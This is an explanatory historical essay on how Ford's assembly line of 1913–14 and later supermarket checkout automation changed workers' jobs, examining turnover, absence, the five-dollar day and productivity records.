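# Assembly lines, automated checkouts and the well-being of workers: the historical evidence

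## What the assembly line and the checkout machine changed in a job

Automation means that a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do. Usually the machine takes over only some of the tasks in a job, which is called partial automation, and the worker's day then depends a good deal on which tasks remain. Two historical cases are unusually well documented. One is the moving assembly line, in which the product travels past workers who each repeat a small task. The Ford Motor Company of Detroit brought it to car making in 1913. The other is the supermarket checkout, where shops have passed parts of the cashier's work to machines and customers since the 1980s.

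Arguments about these cases tend to mix three questions: whether the work got worse, how it changed (in effort, boredom, freedom, health or dealings with customers), and who gained from the extra output (workers through pay, owners through profit or buyers through lower prices). Workers can gain in one respect and lose in another. In January 1914 Ford put an endless chain under its main assembly line and doubled the pay of most of its workers.

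Two more terms, autonomy and machine pacing, recur in nearly all the evidence. Autonomy, which some studies call decision latitude or job control, is how far workers decide the method, order and speed of their work. Under machine pacing, the machine or line sets the speed, so workers lose that part of their autonomy.

### Car assembly before 1908

In its early years, Ford assembled cars from parts supplied by outside machine shops, which did not make them to precise sizes (Raff and Summers, 1986, *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*). Ford's workers therefore had to shape the parts to fit, which took a metalworker's judgement. As late as 1910, about two thirds of the workforce were foremen or mechanics whom the company rated skilled or highly skilled. At Ford, as in most of American industry, such men largely directed their own work and often hired, fired and paid their own helpers.

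Before the assembly line, Ford's workers built each car at one spot on the floor and carried the parts to it. In *My Life and Work* (1922), a memoir probably written with a ghostwriter's help, Henry Ford compares this method to building a house. He complains that a worker without direction spent more time walking about for materials and tools than working. Fitters may have seen the walking differently, since nobody else controlled that time.

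### One model, precise parts, single-purpose machines

In 1909 Henry Ford announced that the company would build only the Model T, on one chassis (the frame with the engine, axles and wheels). This made the later changes to jobs worth paying for, though it changed no jobs by itself. A machine that can make only one part earns back its cost only if the part stays the same and the company needs it in large numbers.

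Ford had begun making more precise parts a little earlier. *How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T* (Potter, 2025) quotes a 1906 advertisement in which the company boasted that every part of its previous car, the Model N, came out exactly alike. That was an advertising claim, not a measurement, but by the Model T a typical tolerance was 1/64 of an inch. Parts that fit at the first attempt don't need filing, so better machining earlier in production made the fitter's main task unnecessary, rather than passing it to a machine on the assembly floor.

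Single-purpose machines reduced the need for skilled machinists, just as precise parts had reduced the need for skilled fitters. Ford's older plant at Piquette Avenue had mostly general-purpose tools, which could do many jobs if the worker knew how to set them up. At Highland Park, which opened in 1910, the company bought or built dozens of machines that each did one operation, such as painting wheels or drilling the holes in a cylinder block, and less skilled men could run them. Riveting the arms onto a crank-case had taken six men with pneumatic hammers and six more to hold the casings. One man at an automatic press replaced them and did five times as much in a day as the twelve had. The noise, which Henry Ford calls terrific, presumably fell too. According to Raff and Summers, single-purpose tools also left machinists less scope to control their own time, so some of the loss of autonomy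 came before the moving assembly line.

Henry Ford denied that he had taken skill out of work, writing that the company had put a higher skill into planning, management and tool building. That is true of the company as a whole, but it means that the skill had moved from the men at the presses to other workers, such as toolmakers. By Ford's own account, most new men learned their jobs within a few hours or days, and 95 per cent of the men in the foundry needed skill in only one operation. Redesigning a job so that it needs less skill or judgement is usually called deskilling.

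### The moving lines of 1913 and 1914

Around 1 April 1913, Ford's engineers tried a moving line on the flywheel magneto, the part that generates current for the ignition. Until then, one man at a bench had built the whole magneto. The engineers split the job into 29 operations along a raised frame, and each man did his part and slid the piece to his neighbour. Henry Ford traced the idea to the overhead trolleys on which Chicago meat packers moved carcasses. Labour time per magneto fell from about 20 minutes to 13 minutes 10 seconds. Raising the line by eight inches cut it to seven minutes in 1914, and experiments with the line's speed cut it to five.

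Those figures are uncertain. Henry Ford also wrote that one man used to assemble 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, or one every 14 or 15 minutes rather than every 20, so the gain may have been threefold, not fourfold. His figures for piston rods are less reliable. He wrote that 28 men assembled 175 units a day before the change and seven men assembled 2,600 after it, which would mean that output per man rose about sixtyfold. Potter puts the gain at 50 per cent. The 175 was probably each man's daily output, since Ford also wrote in his memoir that the job took three minutes.

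The chassis times are better supported, because several accounts agree on them. The table combines the times from *My Life and Work* and Potter with Weber's (2013) history in the trade-magazine article *The Moving Assembly Line Turns 100*.

| Date | Arrangement | Labour time per chassis |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 1913 | Chassis stands still, men come to it | about 12½ hours |
| August 1913 | Rope and windlass pull the chassis; six assemblers walk with it | 5 hours 50 minutes |
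| October 1913 | 140 men at fixed places along a 150-foot line | under 3 hours |
| December 1913 | Line of twice the length, 37 more men | about 20 minutes less |
| April 1914 | Endless chain, waist-high work, 45 operations | 1 hour 33 minutes |

The last figure is the total working time of all the men who assembled one chassis, without the body. People often misread it as the gap between one car and the next. The Henry Ford's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021), a museum's post about a 1915 study of the plant, reports that a finished Model T appeared every 93 minutes, but the museum's own photograph caption, The Henry Ford's *Car Body Assembly Line at Ford's Highland Park Plant, circa 1914*, gives just over one and a half man-hours. The plant's output rules out a 93-minute gap. By April 1914 three parallel lines were producing more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours, according to The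 Henry Ford's *Ford Model T Chassis on Assembly Line at the Highland Park Plant*. That is one every 24 seconds for the plant and one every 72 seconds on each line. A man at a fixed station therefore had a little over a minute for each chassis and repeated his task some 400 times a shift.

The assembly line mainly took over carrying. It brought the work to the worker, who no longer had to fetch anything. Henry Ford's rules were that no man should ever have to stoop, or take more than one step if the company could avoid it. These were real physical improvements. The worker was left doing, in the memoir's phrase, "only one thing with only one movement". One man put in a bolt, another put on the nut, and another tightened it. A Yale engineering student who worked at Ford for a summer some years later, when the methods were much the same, reported that the movements of most jobs took five to ten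 minutes to master.

Control of the pace moved in stages. On the first magneto line the men pushed the pieces by hand, so each worker's speed depended on his neighbours. Accounts differ on the chassis line of 7 October 1913. Ford's centenary article, *Game Changer* (2013), says a winch dragged the chassis on a rope, while Weber says men pushed it along rails. From January 1914 an endless chain moved it. *Game Changer* says engineers slowed down the faster employees and forced the slower ones to speed up. Engineers chose the speed by trial. On the magneto line they tried sixty inches a minute, which was too fast, then eighteen, which was too slow, and settled on forty-four. Henry Ford's rule was that a man should have "every second necessary but not a single unnecessary second". The term "machine pacing" is slightly misleading, because managers set the pace and the machine spared them from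 enforcing it man by man.

Raff and Summers point out that most of Ford's production workers were not on an assembly line in late 1913, although the line's demand for parts increasingly determined their work. The moving line alone therefore cannot explain why workers quit that year. Wilson and McKinlay (2010), in *Rethinking the assembly line*, used more detailed company data than earlier historians had and found that Ford exploited the line intensively to raise productivity. *Reconsidering Ford’s Highland Park assembly line*, also using new data, confirms the effect on labour productivity but concludes that Ford used its line differently from modern ones, within a more flexible system. Findings about car workers of the 1950s or 1970s may therefore not apply directly to 1914.

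### Three forms of checkout

A conventional cashier scans the goods, packs them and takes the payment. The economists Gong and Png, who ran an experiment in a Singapore supermarket group, describe payment in *Automation Enables Specialization* (2022) as the harder part, especially when it is in cash, because it demands concentration and causes stress. The cashier sets her own pace, within limits. A queue puts pressure on her, but the next item does not move past her if she is slow.

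In scan-only checkout, the cashier scans and packs, then sends the customer to a separate kiosk to pay by cash or card. Supermarkets in Japan, China and Singapore have adopted it. The Singapore group did so in 2015, after the government had reversed its liberal policy on foreign workers, to attract local people to the job and raise each cashier's productivity. The customer now feeds in the money and the machine counts it. The cashier still controls how fast her hands move, but she loses the change of activity between one basket and the next. Gong and Png observe that the machine took over the relatively skilled part of the job, as Ford's machine tools did, though a cashier may be glad to lose this task, whereas a machinist would have missed his.

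With self-checkout, customers scan their own shopping and pay at a machine, while an attendant watches several machines. Kroger, an American grocery chain, introduced the first ones in Atlanta in 1986. Self-checkout removes the cashier from the lane, but shops still need staff to tend the machines, so Gong and Png's description of it as replacing the cashier completely is not quite right for the shop as a whole. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way* (Eom and Schneider, 2024), a brief based on surveys of American retail and food-service workers, describes staff who supervise the machines, correct errors, clear false anti-theft alarms and calm irritated customers. Of the grocery workers surveyed, 58 per cent had self-checkout in their store.

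Very little of self-checkout is automation in the strict sense, because a person still scans each item, though it is now the unpaid customer. The machine takes payment and does some of the monitoring, while the attendant handles the cases in which the machine or the customer has failed. The attendant's work is not machine-paced as it was at Highland Park, where the line's speed was set in inches per minute. But alarms and customers waving for help largely determine what the attendant does next, which takes away another part of autonomy, control over the order of the work.

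### How researchers measure well-being at work

No instrument reads off directly whether a job is good to do, so researchers have relied on several indirect measures.

Quitting and absence are the oldest measures of workers' well-being, because companies record them for their own purposes. The turnover rate is the number of workers who leave in a year divided by the average number on the payroll. At Ford it reached 370 per cent in 1913. Turnover measures behaviour rather than opinion, but people also quit because a nearby factory is hiring.

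Surveys can measure things that payroll records don't. Eom and Schneider, for instance, use a survey in which workers rate how often they feel respected by customers, on a five-step scale from "never" to "always". But the unhappiest workers may have left before the survey. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people in a job are those who chose it or stayed in it.

Researchers can measure stress hormones and heart rate during and after a shift without relying on what workers are willing to tell an interviewer. Coffee, exertion and lack of sleep also affect these measures, so the comparison has to control for them.

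Economists look at how much pay people would give up for a better job. They also look at the compensating differential, the extra pay workers require to accept an unpleasant one. Both measures express working conditions in money, so a loss of autonomy can be compared with a rise in wages.

Illness, particularly heart disease, is the most serious outcome and the slowest to appear. Workers may have changed jobs several times before they become ill, and those already unwell tend to leave the hardest jobs early.

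All of these measures need a comparison, and for Ford much of the answer depends on which one is chosen. The line workers of 1914 were mostly not the men who had been fitters in 1908. Raff and Summers report that by 1914 three quarters of the workforce was foreign-born, and more than half were recent immigrants from unindustrialised regions of southern and eastern Europe. A fitter who stayed on lost most of what had made the job his own. A man who had just left a farm had never had that job, and his alternative in Detroit was probably other unskilled work, perhaps heavier and worse paid. So the job could get worse while many of the people who held it became better off. Checkouts allow a cleaner test because the same cashier can work both ways. Gong and Png rotated cashiers between conventional and scan-only counters from one day to the next.

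## Ford's records of quitting and absence, 1912 to 1915

In 1913 the Ford Motor Company employed 13,623 people on average, and 50,448 left. That is a turnover rate of 370 per cent, which means the average job had to be refilled about every 99 days. The usual explanation is the assembly line. According to The Henry Ford's museum caption *Crowd of Applicants outside Highland Park Plant after Five Dollar Day Announcement*, workers disliked the new methods so much that turnover had reached 380 per cent by late 1913.

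### Counting the leavers

Raff and Summers took their yearly figures from Sumner Slichter, an economist who published a study of factory turnover in 1921.

| Year | Average number employed | Resigned | Laid off | Discharged | All who left | Turnover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 13,623 | 39,575 | 2,383 | 8,490 | 50,448 | 370% |
| 1914 | 12,115 | 5,199 | 385 | 926 | 6,508 | 54% |
| 1915 | 18,028 | 2,871 | 23 | 27 | 2,931 | 16% |

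(The three kinds of departure miss the totals for 1914 and 1915 by a few men.)

Other people who had seen the company's records gave different counts, two of which appear in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proceedings of Employment Managers' Conference* (1916). Boyd Fisher, of the Detroit Board of Commerce, told the conference that Ford hired 54,000 men between October 1912 and October 1913 to keep 13,000 at work. Charles Winslow, who had studied Detroit's employment records for the government, said that 56,000 left in 1913. On these counts, the yearly turnover rate was somewhere between 370 and 430 per cent.

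John R. Lee, Ford's first personnel manager, recalled even higher turnover in an article that Bloomfield and Willits (1916) printed in *Personnel and Employment Problems in Industrial Management*. He wrote that the company used to hire 40 to 60 per cent of its force every month. That would be at least 480 per cent a year, so he was probably describing the bad months.

Not all of these men chose to leave. The company discharged 8,490 in 1913, a sixth of all who left and the equivalent of more than half its workforce. Without discharges and lay-offs, the turnover rate would have been about 290 per cent, which is still very high but a better guide to what workers wanted.

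Detailed figures survive for only four months. Raff and Summers collected them from the trade journalist Abell and from Henry Ford's testimony to a federal commission.

| Month | Five-day men | Discharges | Quits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1912 | 3,594 | 176 | 386 | 4,156 |
| March 1913 | 5,156 | 1,276 | 870 | 7,302 |
| October 1913 | 322 | 137 | 326 | 785 |
| March 1914 | 166 | 166 | 115 | 447 |

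A five-day man was a worker who had missed five working days in a row without an excuse. The company treated him as having quit, presumably without learning why he had stayed away. He might have found a better job, gone back to his family, fallen ill or had enough of Ford. Five-day men made up 71 per cent of the leavers in March 1913, while only 12 per cent quit formally. Most of Slichter's 39,575 resignations must therefore have been by men who never said they were resigning.

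### Absence

The absence figures come from single days. On 6 October 1913, 1,250 of 12,548 workers were absent, or 10 per cent. On the same date a year later, 311 of 12,645 were absent, or 2.5 per cent. The first date was a Monday and the second a Tuesday, and since men were probably more likely to miss a Monday, the comparison may overstate the fall a little. But 10 per cent does not seem to have been unusual for the time. *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (Raff, 1988) gives a figure of up to 10.5 per cent for late 1913, and Raff and Summers estimate that on an ordinary day the company needed 1,300 or 1,400 substitutes, each new to the task.

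Absence and quitting overlap in these records. Ford counted a five-day man as absent for five days before striking him off. The 5,156 five-day men of March 1913 therefore account for about 25,800 days of absence, an average of nearly 1,000 men on each of the month's 26 working days, or about 7 per cent of the workforce. If absence in March was close to 10 per cent, most of the missing men had already quit.

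In October, by contrast, at most 322 of the 1,250 men absent on the 6th can have become five-day men, so the great majority either had an excuse or came back within the week. This fits Slichter's view that factory workers, who had no formal holidays, took days off to recover from the routine. Ford's chassis line first ran on 7 October, so if Slichter was right, workers already needed these days off before the line started.

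Part of the later fall in absence came from checking up on absentees. By 1916, according to George Bundy, Ford's employment manager, the company sent a doctor or another employee to check on every absentee, and a man without a good excuse had to come in and explain himself. Lee put absence by then at under half a per cent, outside epidemics, and credited "eternal vigilance". Workers who came in to avoid such a visit may have liked the job no better than before.

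### Did the assembly line drive workers out?

Ford started its first moving line, for magnetos, around 1 April 1913. More than 4,000 workers had left in December 1912, and 7,302, more than half the average workforce, left in the month before the line started. These workers cannot have left because of a moving line, since Ford did not yet have one. Fisher's count of 54,000 hirings also ends in October 1913, just as the chassis line was beginning.

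The lines also employed too few people to account for more than 50,000 departures in a year. The chassis line of October 1913 had 140 men, about one in ninety of the workforce. If all of them had left and been replaced every month for a year, that would have made about 1,700 departures. Ford had other, smaller lines by then, but most production workers did not yet work on a line at the end of 1913. Even the museum's caption places the peak in turnover before the lines were fully in place.

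Fewer workers left Ford in October 1913 than in any other month of that year for which figures survive. This is weak evidence that men accepted the chassis line, because Lee's reforms of pay and discipline began on the first of that month. Turnover fell to 54 per cent in 1914 and 16 per cent in 1915 while moving lines spread through the plant, but this is also weak evidence of acceptance, because the company had doubled most workers' pay in January 1914.

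Ford's rate also looks less unusual when compared with those of other Detroit employers. Slichter found that rates of 200 per cent were common in the city, and Raff puts Ford's at one and a half to two times the usual level. *Labor Turnover in Industry*, a statistical study of employers' records from the 1910s, gives yearly departures as a percentage of the workforce for five anonymous car and parts makers in Detroit in 1913–14. The plant at 60 per cent is almost certainly Ford after the pay rise, because Ford's 6,508 departures in 1914 divided by that plant's 10,904 full-year workers give exactly its rate. The other four ranged from 72 to 276 per cent, in a year when jobs were already becoming scarcer. So at least one other Detroit car maker was losing workers at a rate not far below Ford's before the pay rise.

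That leaves Ford's turnover perhaps 170 percentage points above the common Detroit rate. The kind of work probably explains some of the gap. Raff cites figures showing that in October 1913 about 72 per cent of Ford's jobs were clearly unskilled and only 2 per cent clearly skilled, with the rest hard to classify, whereas in the rest of the car industry skilled workers outnumbered unskilled by roughly five to one. A man who has learned his job in ten minutes gives up no trade by leaving, and he can learn the next job just as fast. One would expect high turnover in such work even if the men did not hate it.

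Some workers plainly hated the work. Raff and Summers quote workers' remarks from Meyer's *The Five Dollar Day* (1981), a history of Ford's labour policy. One labourer joked that if he went on fitting nut number 86 for another 86 days he would be "Nut No. 86 in the Pontiac bughouse", meaning the asylum north of Detroit. A student who worked at the plant complained that you had to keep at it from the morning until the bell, and that anyone who could not keep up production had to leave. The student was describing a later period and the labourer's joke is undated, so neither remark shows why men left in the spring of 1913.

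Lee wrote in a 1916 article that three years earlier, managers in Ford's manufacturing department had been able to say "hurry up" in forty or fifty languages or dialects. This suggests that much of the pressure on Ford's workers in early 1913 came from foremen shouting at them. By then, single-purpose machines had already narrowed most of the jobs.

So the familiar claim that the moving line drove workers to quit is wrong, at least for the departures of 1912 and most of 1913. The dates are compatible with a weaker claim, that workers left because Ford had made their jobs monotonous and hurried. Judging that claim requires knowing why the men left, and the closest thing to an answer is the report that Ford's management asked Lee to write.

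### Lee's report and the reforms of October 1913

In the summer of 1913 Lee studied conditions at Ford, compared them with other plants and named five main causes of discontent:

- hours that were too long, in work that was exhausting;
- low wages;
- bad housing and trouble at home;
- unsanitary and otherwise undesirable shop conditions;
- unintelligent handling of the men by foremen and superintendents, which he thought was perhaps the most important.

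Lee's list does not mention monotony, or the speed of the work unless the word "exhausting" covers it. Fisher's list of reasons why men quit, drawn from American factories generally, also omits both. He mentions pay, hours, unequal rates within a department, bad light, dirty toilets, and workmates who ganged up on men of another race or religion. Raff and Summers note that other observers did blame monotony. Lee and Fisher were both looking for problems that an employment department could fix without changing production methods, so they had little reason to dwell on the work itself. Their lists are decent evidence that pay and foremen mattered, but the omission of monotony does little to show that it was unimportant.

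On 1 October 1913 the company acted on three of Lee's five points. It raised pay by about 15 per cent. Lee recalled that the company also cut the working day from ten hours to nine, which would mean hourly pay rose by about 28 per cent. The company replaced 69 rates of pay, which foremen had assigned largely as they liked, with eight rates tied to skill, and it automatically checked on men whose advancement was slow.

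The third change limited foremen's power to sack workers. A foreman could still send a man out of his own department, but the employment office then investigated and usually tried him somewhere else. Lee describes a tailor or tinsmith who had ended up in the machine shop because, while queuing for a job, he repeated whatever the man ahead of him had said. Some of Ford's turnover therefore came from hiring men in a hurry for work they could not do, and then firing them.

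Departures fell to 785 in October, about a ninth of the March figure. Discharges dropped from 1,276 to 137, as expected once foremen could no longer dismiss men on their own authority. The fall in five-day men, from 5,156 to 322, matters more because those men had been leaving of their own accord. Apart from the new chassis line, the machines and tasks were the same as in September. If the change in pay and supervision caused the fall, much of the earlier quitting had been over pay and supervision.

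The improvement may not have lasted. Raff and Summers, relying on the historian David Hounshell, report that turnover appears to have risen sharply again in November and December. Allan Nevins, who wrote the company's authorised history, believed that the October reforms had met the factory's needs, but Raff and Summers criticise him for apparently looking only at October. They give no numbers for November and December and suspect that the detailed records have not survived.

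The reported rise is the best evidence for the familiar claim. Ford was extending its moving lines at the end of 1913, when the economy was already weakening and men should have been less willing to quit. A rise in quitting under those conditions would suggest that the work was getting worse in some way. But nobody can now tell how many of the men who left in those two months quit and how many the company laid off for lack of work.

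The recession also makes the drop after 1913 hard to interpret. It had reached the area around Detroit by late 1913 and the city by late spring 1914. The number of people receiving poor relief in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, rose from 5,266 in the year to June 1913 to 8,932 the next year and 19,085 the year after.

Workers across America were leaving their jobs less often by then. Sundstrom's *Monthly turnover rates in manufacturing, by type of turnover* gives the number of factory workers leaving each month as 11.2 in every 100 in 1913, 7.3 in 1914 and 5.2 in 1915. Had Ford's rate fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 240 per cent in 1914 and 170 per cent in 1915. By this estimate, the national trend explains roughly two fifths of Ford's fall in the first year and rather more than half of the fall over both years. The national series may well include Ford's own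 records, which would exaggerate the trend somewhat. In earlier work that he and Summers cite, Raff attributed up to half of Ford's fall to the recession.

### What quitting can reveal about a job

People leave a job when they dislike it and also when they can get another. Owen, in *History of Labor Turnover in the U.S.*, describes how some investigators of the 1910s took high turnover as a sign of discontent, while others attributed it to seasonal and cyclical lay-offs. Yearly rates above 100 per cent were normal in American industry at the time. Most of this turnover was voluntary quitting, which rose and fell with the demand for labour. In Sundstrom's series, 2.7 of every 100 factory workers quit each month in 1929 and only 0.9 in 1932, because other jobs had become scarce rather than because factory work had become more pleasant.

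Low turnover, such as the 16 per cent of 1915, is therefore poor evidence that men enjoyed their work. Leslie McDonnell, a Ford worker of the period, recalled that it would almost have taken a rifle to separate the average employee from the payroll, which describes an attachment to the pay rather than the work.

Ford's 370 per cent turnover in 1913 may have been concentrated among some of its workers. If 9,000 of its 13,623 places had never changed hands that year, the other 4,600 would have had to change hands eleven times each, or about every five weeks, to produce the same rate. The real pattern was surely less extreme, but new recruits in this industry did leave much faster than long-serving workers. *Labor Turnover in Industry* reports that at five car and parts makers, 65 per cent of the workers who joined in the year to May 1918 had left before completing a year, though that was in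 wartime, when employers were competing for men. Some leavers also came back. Among 44,166 employees of six firms in the same study, nearly a quarter had joined the same firm more than once. Ford's 50,448 departures therefore involved fewer than 50,448 people, and many were probably by men who had tried the place for a few days or weeks.

Ford had no trouble finding replacements, even before it doubled its pay. By 1913, according to one contemporary, the queue outside its employment office was a sight for tourists. Thousands of men took jobs at Ford each month, and thousands quit. Taking the job and later quitting could both be sound decisions, since a man in the queue knew the wage but not what ten hours at the machines would be like.

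Quitting is most informative when the worker gives up something to take a real alternative. Charles Madison, a skilled mechanic, left the Dodge car works for Ford and then went back, because after a day at Ford he was too tired to read anything serious or go to a concert. Dodge was glad to have him back, but an immigrant labourer who was just as tired had no such offer, and if he stayed, he appears in the records as a satisfied worker.

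Winslow told the 1916 conference about shop assistants who came to Ford for the higher pay, reached five dollars a day, found that they could not "stand the gaff" and resigned. They preferred to sell ribbon for 12 or 15 dollars a week, giving up at least half of the 30 dollars they could earn in a six-day week at Ford. Winslow did not count them, and he added that by then men were not leaving Ford in great numbers.

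## The five-dollar day and how Ford divided the gains

On 5 January 1914, Henry Ford and his business manager, James Couzens, told reporters from three Detroit newspapers that from 12 January the company would pay at least $5 for eight hours' work. The minimum had been about $2.34 for nine hours, so minimum hourly pay rose from 26 cents to 62½ cents, and a man who worked 300 days a year stood to earn about $800 more. According to Raff and Summers, the company expected the change to cost $10 million in 1914, about half its forecast profit.

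### The conditions

The company called the extra money a share of profits, not wages. Lee, the personnel manager whose article Bloomfield and Willits printed, gave the lowest rate in 1916 as 34 cents an hour in wages plus 28½ cents in profits. Calling the money profits let the company treat it as a gift, which it could attach conditions to and withdraw if business went badly. At first the company committed to the payments for only one year.

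Married men qualified if they lived with and looked after their families, and single men over 22 if they had thrifty habits. Women and younger men qualified only if they were the sole support of a relative. Ford officials explained to the *New York Times* that women were not usually heads of families. The writer Robert Conot, whom Raff and Summers quote, suspected another reason. Women were unlikely to drink, miss work or move from job to job, so the company had little to gain by paying them more. Ford extended the five-dollar day to women in October 1916, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

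From the autumn of 1914, a new man also had to work at Ford for six months before he received a share of the profits, so the company never paid five dollars a day to recruits who left within weeks, as so many had in 1913.

A new Sociological Department judged whether each man lived properly. Lee put its staff at 30 investigators, later 50; Raff and Summers give 150. They visited workers at home and, according to The Henry Ford's *Factory Facts from Ford*, checked their bank deposits. Lee wrote that moving house without telling the company was one of the greatest crimes a Ford man could commit. Drinking, gambling, an untidy house or a failure to save could cost a man his share. If he reformed within 30 days, he got all the money back. After 60 days he got 75 per cent, and after five months 25 per cent. Charities received the money he forfeited. If he had not reformed after six months, the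 company dismissed him.

With the raise, workers got a shorter day and much more money, but they lost some of their privacy. The company said they welcomed the visits, but few men would have complained to a visitor who could halve their pay.

Most men qualified. Lee reported that 69 per cent did so in the first six months, 87 per cent after a year and about 90 per cent by 1916, though his figures seem to leave out men with less than six months' service. Henry Ford claimed 99 per cent. Lee also reported that the workers' savings had grown from about $1 million to more than $6 million in two years, while the workforce had grown from 13,000 to 24,000. Savings per man therefore rose from under $80 to about $250. Men saved partly because they had to in order to keep their share, but the savings belonged to them.

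### Three explanations

The raise is a puzzle for economists because Ford already had more applicants than jobs. They have explained it in three main ways.

The first explanation is a compensating differential. On this view, the work had become so dull and hurried that Ford had to pay five dollars a day to get people to do it.

An efficiency wage is one that a firm sets above the market rate because doing so raises its profit. Higher pay might attract more capable applicants, reduce the cost of replacing workers who quit, make workers try harder for fear of losing a good job, or improve their morale.

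In rent sharing, a firm with unusually high profits passes part of them to its workers, out of generosity or because the workers could make trouble. Ford had such profits, which averaged 118 per cent of the company's tangible assets in the five years to March 1913. By 1913 the Model T had 96 per cent of the market for cars at $600 or less.

| Explanation | Applicants after the raise | Men already at Ford | Output and profit |
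|---|---|---|---|
| Compensating differential | Roughly enough to fill the jobs | Some still leave, because the new bargain doesn't suit them | Output need not rise |
| Efficiency wage | Far more than the jobs | Few leave | Output rises enough to pay for the raise |
| Rent sharing | Far more than the jobs | Few leave | Output need not rise, and owners give up some profit |

### Queues and quitting

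According to Matouschek and Klopfenstein's (2023) business-school case study, *Henry Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, 10,000 people gathered at the employment window the morning after the announcement, some of them from three o'clock. There were 12,000 on 12 January, during a blizzard. The crowd rioted, the police turned a fire hose on it, and the men came back once they had dried or changed their clothes. So many people moved to Detroit hoping for a job that the company eventually hired only men who had lived there for six months.

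The queues are weaker evidence than they seem, because Detroit was sliding into a recession and Ford had already drawn queues when it paid $2.34 a day. The applicants may also not have known what the work was like. But more than a year later, when word of the conditions must have spread, two men were still charging 50 cents or a dollar to write letters of application to Ford, until the company's lawyers persuaded them to stop.

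Ford's workers, who knew the conditions firsthand, became much less likely to leave. By 1915 Ford's turnover rate was about a quarter of the national factory rate in Sundstrom's series. The recession cannot explain that gap, since it affected other factories too. If five dollars had only just made up for the conditions, Ford should have lost men about as fast as other employers did.

In a subtler version of the compensating-differential argument, Dassbach (1991) holds in *The Origins of Fordism* that the company raised pay to prevent a huge increase in quitting that mass production was about to cause. That fits the reported rise in turnover at the end of 1913 and may well explain part of the raise. It cannot explain all of it, because a wage just high enough to keep the existing workers would not have left so many others waiting outside for jobs.

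### The saving on turnover

If the raise was an efficiency wage, it had to bring in money somewhere, and the obvious place to look is the cost of replacing 50,000 men a year. Raff and Summers write the full daily cost of a worker as

c = w + (i + q)T

Here w is the daily wage, T the cost of training a new man, q the proportion of the workforce that leaves each day, and i the daily interest on the money spent on training. One day's interest on a few dollars is negligible, so i can be ignored.

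Turnover of 370 per cent a year is about 1.01 per cent a day, and 54 per cent a year is 0.15 per cent a day, a difference of a little under 0.9 percentage points. Raff and Summers remove the part they attribute to the recession, which leaves 0.52. For T they use $30, six days' pay at the new rate, which they consider somewhere between accurate and generous given a 1917 company survey of training times. The saving is then 0.0052 × $30, or about $0.16 a day.

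Lower turnover paid for 6 per cent of the raise of $2.66 a day, or 19 per cent if we compare March 1913, the worst month on record, with March 1914. It would have covered the whole raise only if training a man cost about $510, more than a hundred days' pay, but most men at the plant learned their jobs within hours or days. Philadelphia employers quoted in Bloomfield and Willits thought that an unnecessary dismissal cost them between $30 and $100. Even at $100, Ford would have saved only 52 cents a day per worker.

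Raff and Summers admit that the formula leaves out some costs. Foremen never knew how many men would turn up, one departure could set several men moving between jobs, and discontented men quarrelled with foremen or damaged equipment. Nobody has estimated these costs, but they would have to be many times the cost of training for the argument to hold.

Ford cannot have introduced the five-dollar day to attract better applicants either. Arnold and Faurote, two journalists who studied the plant, wrote that the company preferred machine operators who had "nothing to unlearn". Ford also did not try to replace its existing men with more skilled ones.

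### More work from each man

That leaves effort. The trade journalist Abell calculated from Henry Ford's testimony to a federal commission that the company made 15 per cent more cars a day in 1914 than in 1913, with about 14 per cent fewer workers. That is a third more cars per worker per day, and about 50 per cent more per hour, since the working day had shrunk from nine hours to eight. The true gain was larger, because the company had begun to make parts that it used to buy.

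Raff and Summers also estimated the jump statistically, allowing for the seasons and the existing trend. They put it at 40 to 70 per cent, but their estimates are in logarithms, and converting them exactly gives roughly 50 to 90 per cent. The margins of error are so wide that the lowest estimate is compatible with a gain of only about 10 per cent.

The effects of the raise are hard to separate from those of the moving lines, because the endless chain started under the chassis line in the same month as the raise and other moving lines were spreading through the plant. The company's cost records for the Model T chassis help a little.

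| Month | Materials | Labour | Overhead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1913 | $122.23 | $17.03 | $22.66 | $161.92 |
| March 1914 | $105.07 | $23.54 | $31.40 | $160.01 |
| June 1914 | $106.29 | $26.18 | $34.94 | $167.41 |
| September 1914 | $94.69 | $25.86 | $34.54 | $155.09 |
| December 1914 | $99.28 | $24.39 | $32.52 | $156.19 |

Overhead is four thirds of labour in every row, so the accountants evidently added it as a fixed percentage, and that column adds no information. Labour cost per chassis rose by 43 per cent over the year, from $17.03 to $24.39. Arnold and Faurote's claim that labour costs had fallen every day since the end of 1913 is therefore wrong, unless they were counting hours. But pay rose by much more. At the old minimum rate, $17.03 would have paid for about 65 hours of work, and at the new one $24.39 paid for 39. Many men earned more than the minimum, so the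 true hours were lower in both years, but the fall was clearly large.

Very little of that decline can have come from the chassis line, which saved just over an hour per chassis between December 1913 and April 1914. The rest came from other moving lines, better machines or harder work elsewhere in the plant.

Lee's article gives some departmental figures that bear on harder work, and the last column of the table follows from them.

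| Department | Output in a nine-hour day, before | Output in an eight-hour day, by 1916 | Gain per man-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | 6,125 | 7,200 | 32% |
| Radiator cores | 750 | 1,300 | 95% |
| Fenders | 38 | 50 | 48% |
| Petrol tanks | 800 (65 men) | 1,200 (60 men) | 83% |

The motor figures must be for a six-day week rather than a day, since Ford sold only 308,000 cars in all of 1914, but this does not affect the comparison. They are the most useful of the four because Lee states that the number of men and the layout were practically unchanged. It is therefore a fair guess that pace, practice and small improvements in method raised output by about a third. Lee was defending the programme and presumably chose departments that had done well, so the plant-wide gain may have been smaller.

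Lee described the extra output as a free-will offering, and wrote that the company's difficulty was now to keep men from doing too much. Klann, a production foreman at the time, recalled that management called the foremen in and demanded double the output in return for the doubled pay, so in assembly they "just simply turned up the speed of the lines". His is only one man's recollection, and he gives no speeds. Still, he had no obvious reason to invent an order that he had carried out himself, while Lee was addressing other employers. They may both be right about different departments, since men making fenders in a group could choose to work faster, while men on the line had no say in their pace.

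The men had reason to put up with it, because anyone who lost a place at Ford faced going back to about half the pay, and the company made sure they knew this. Soon after the raise, nearly a thousand Greek and Russian Orthodox workers stayed away to celebrate their Christmas. Newspapers widely reported that Ford had dismissed them, though one trade magazine reported that the company only sent them home for a day. By 1916, Lee reported a single dismissal in six months.

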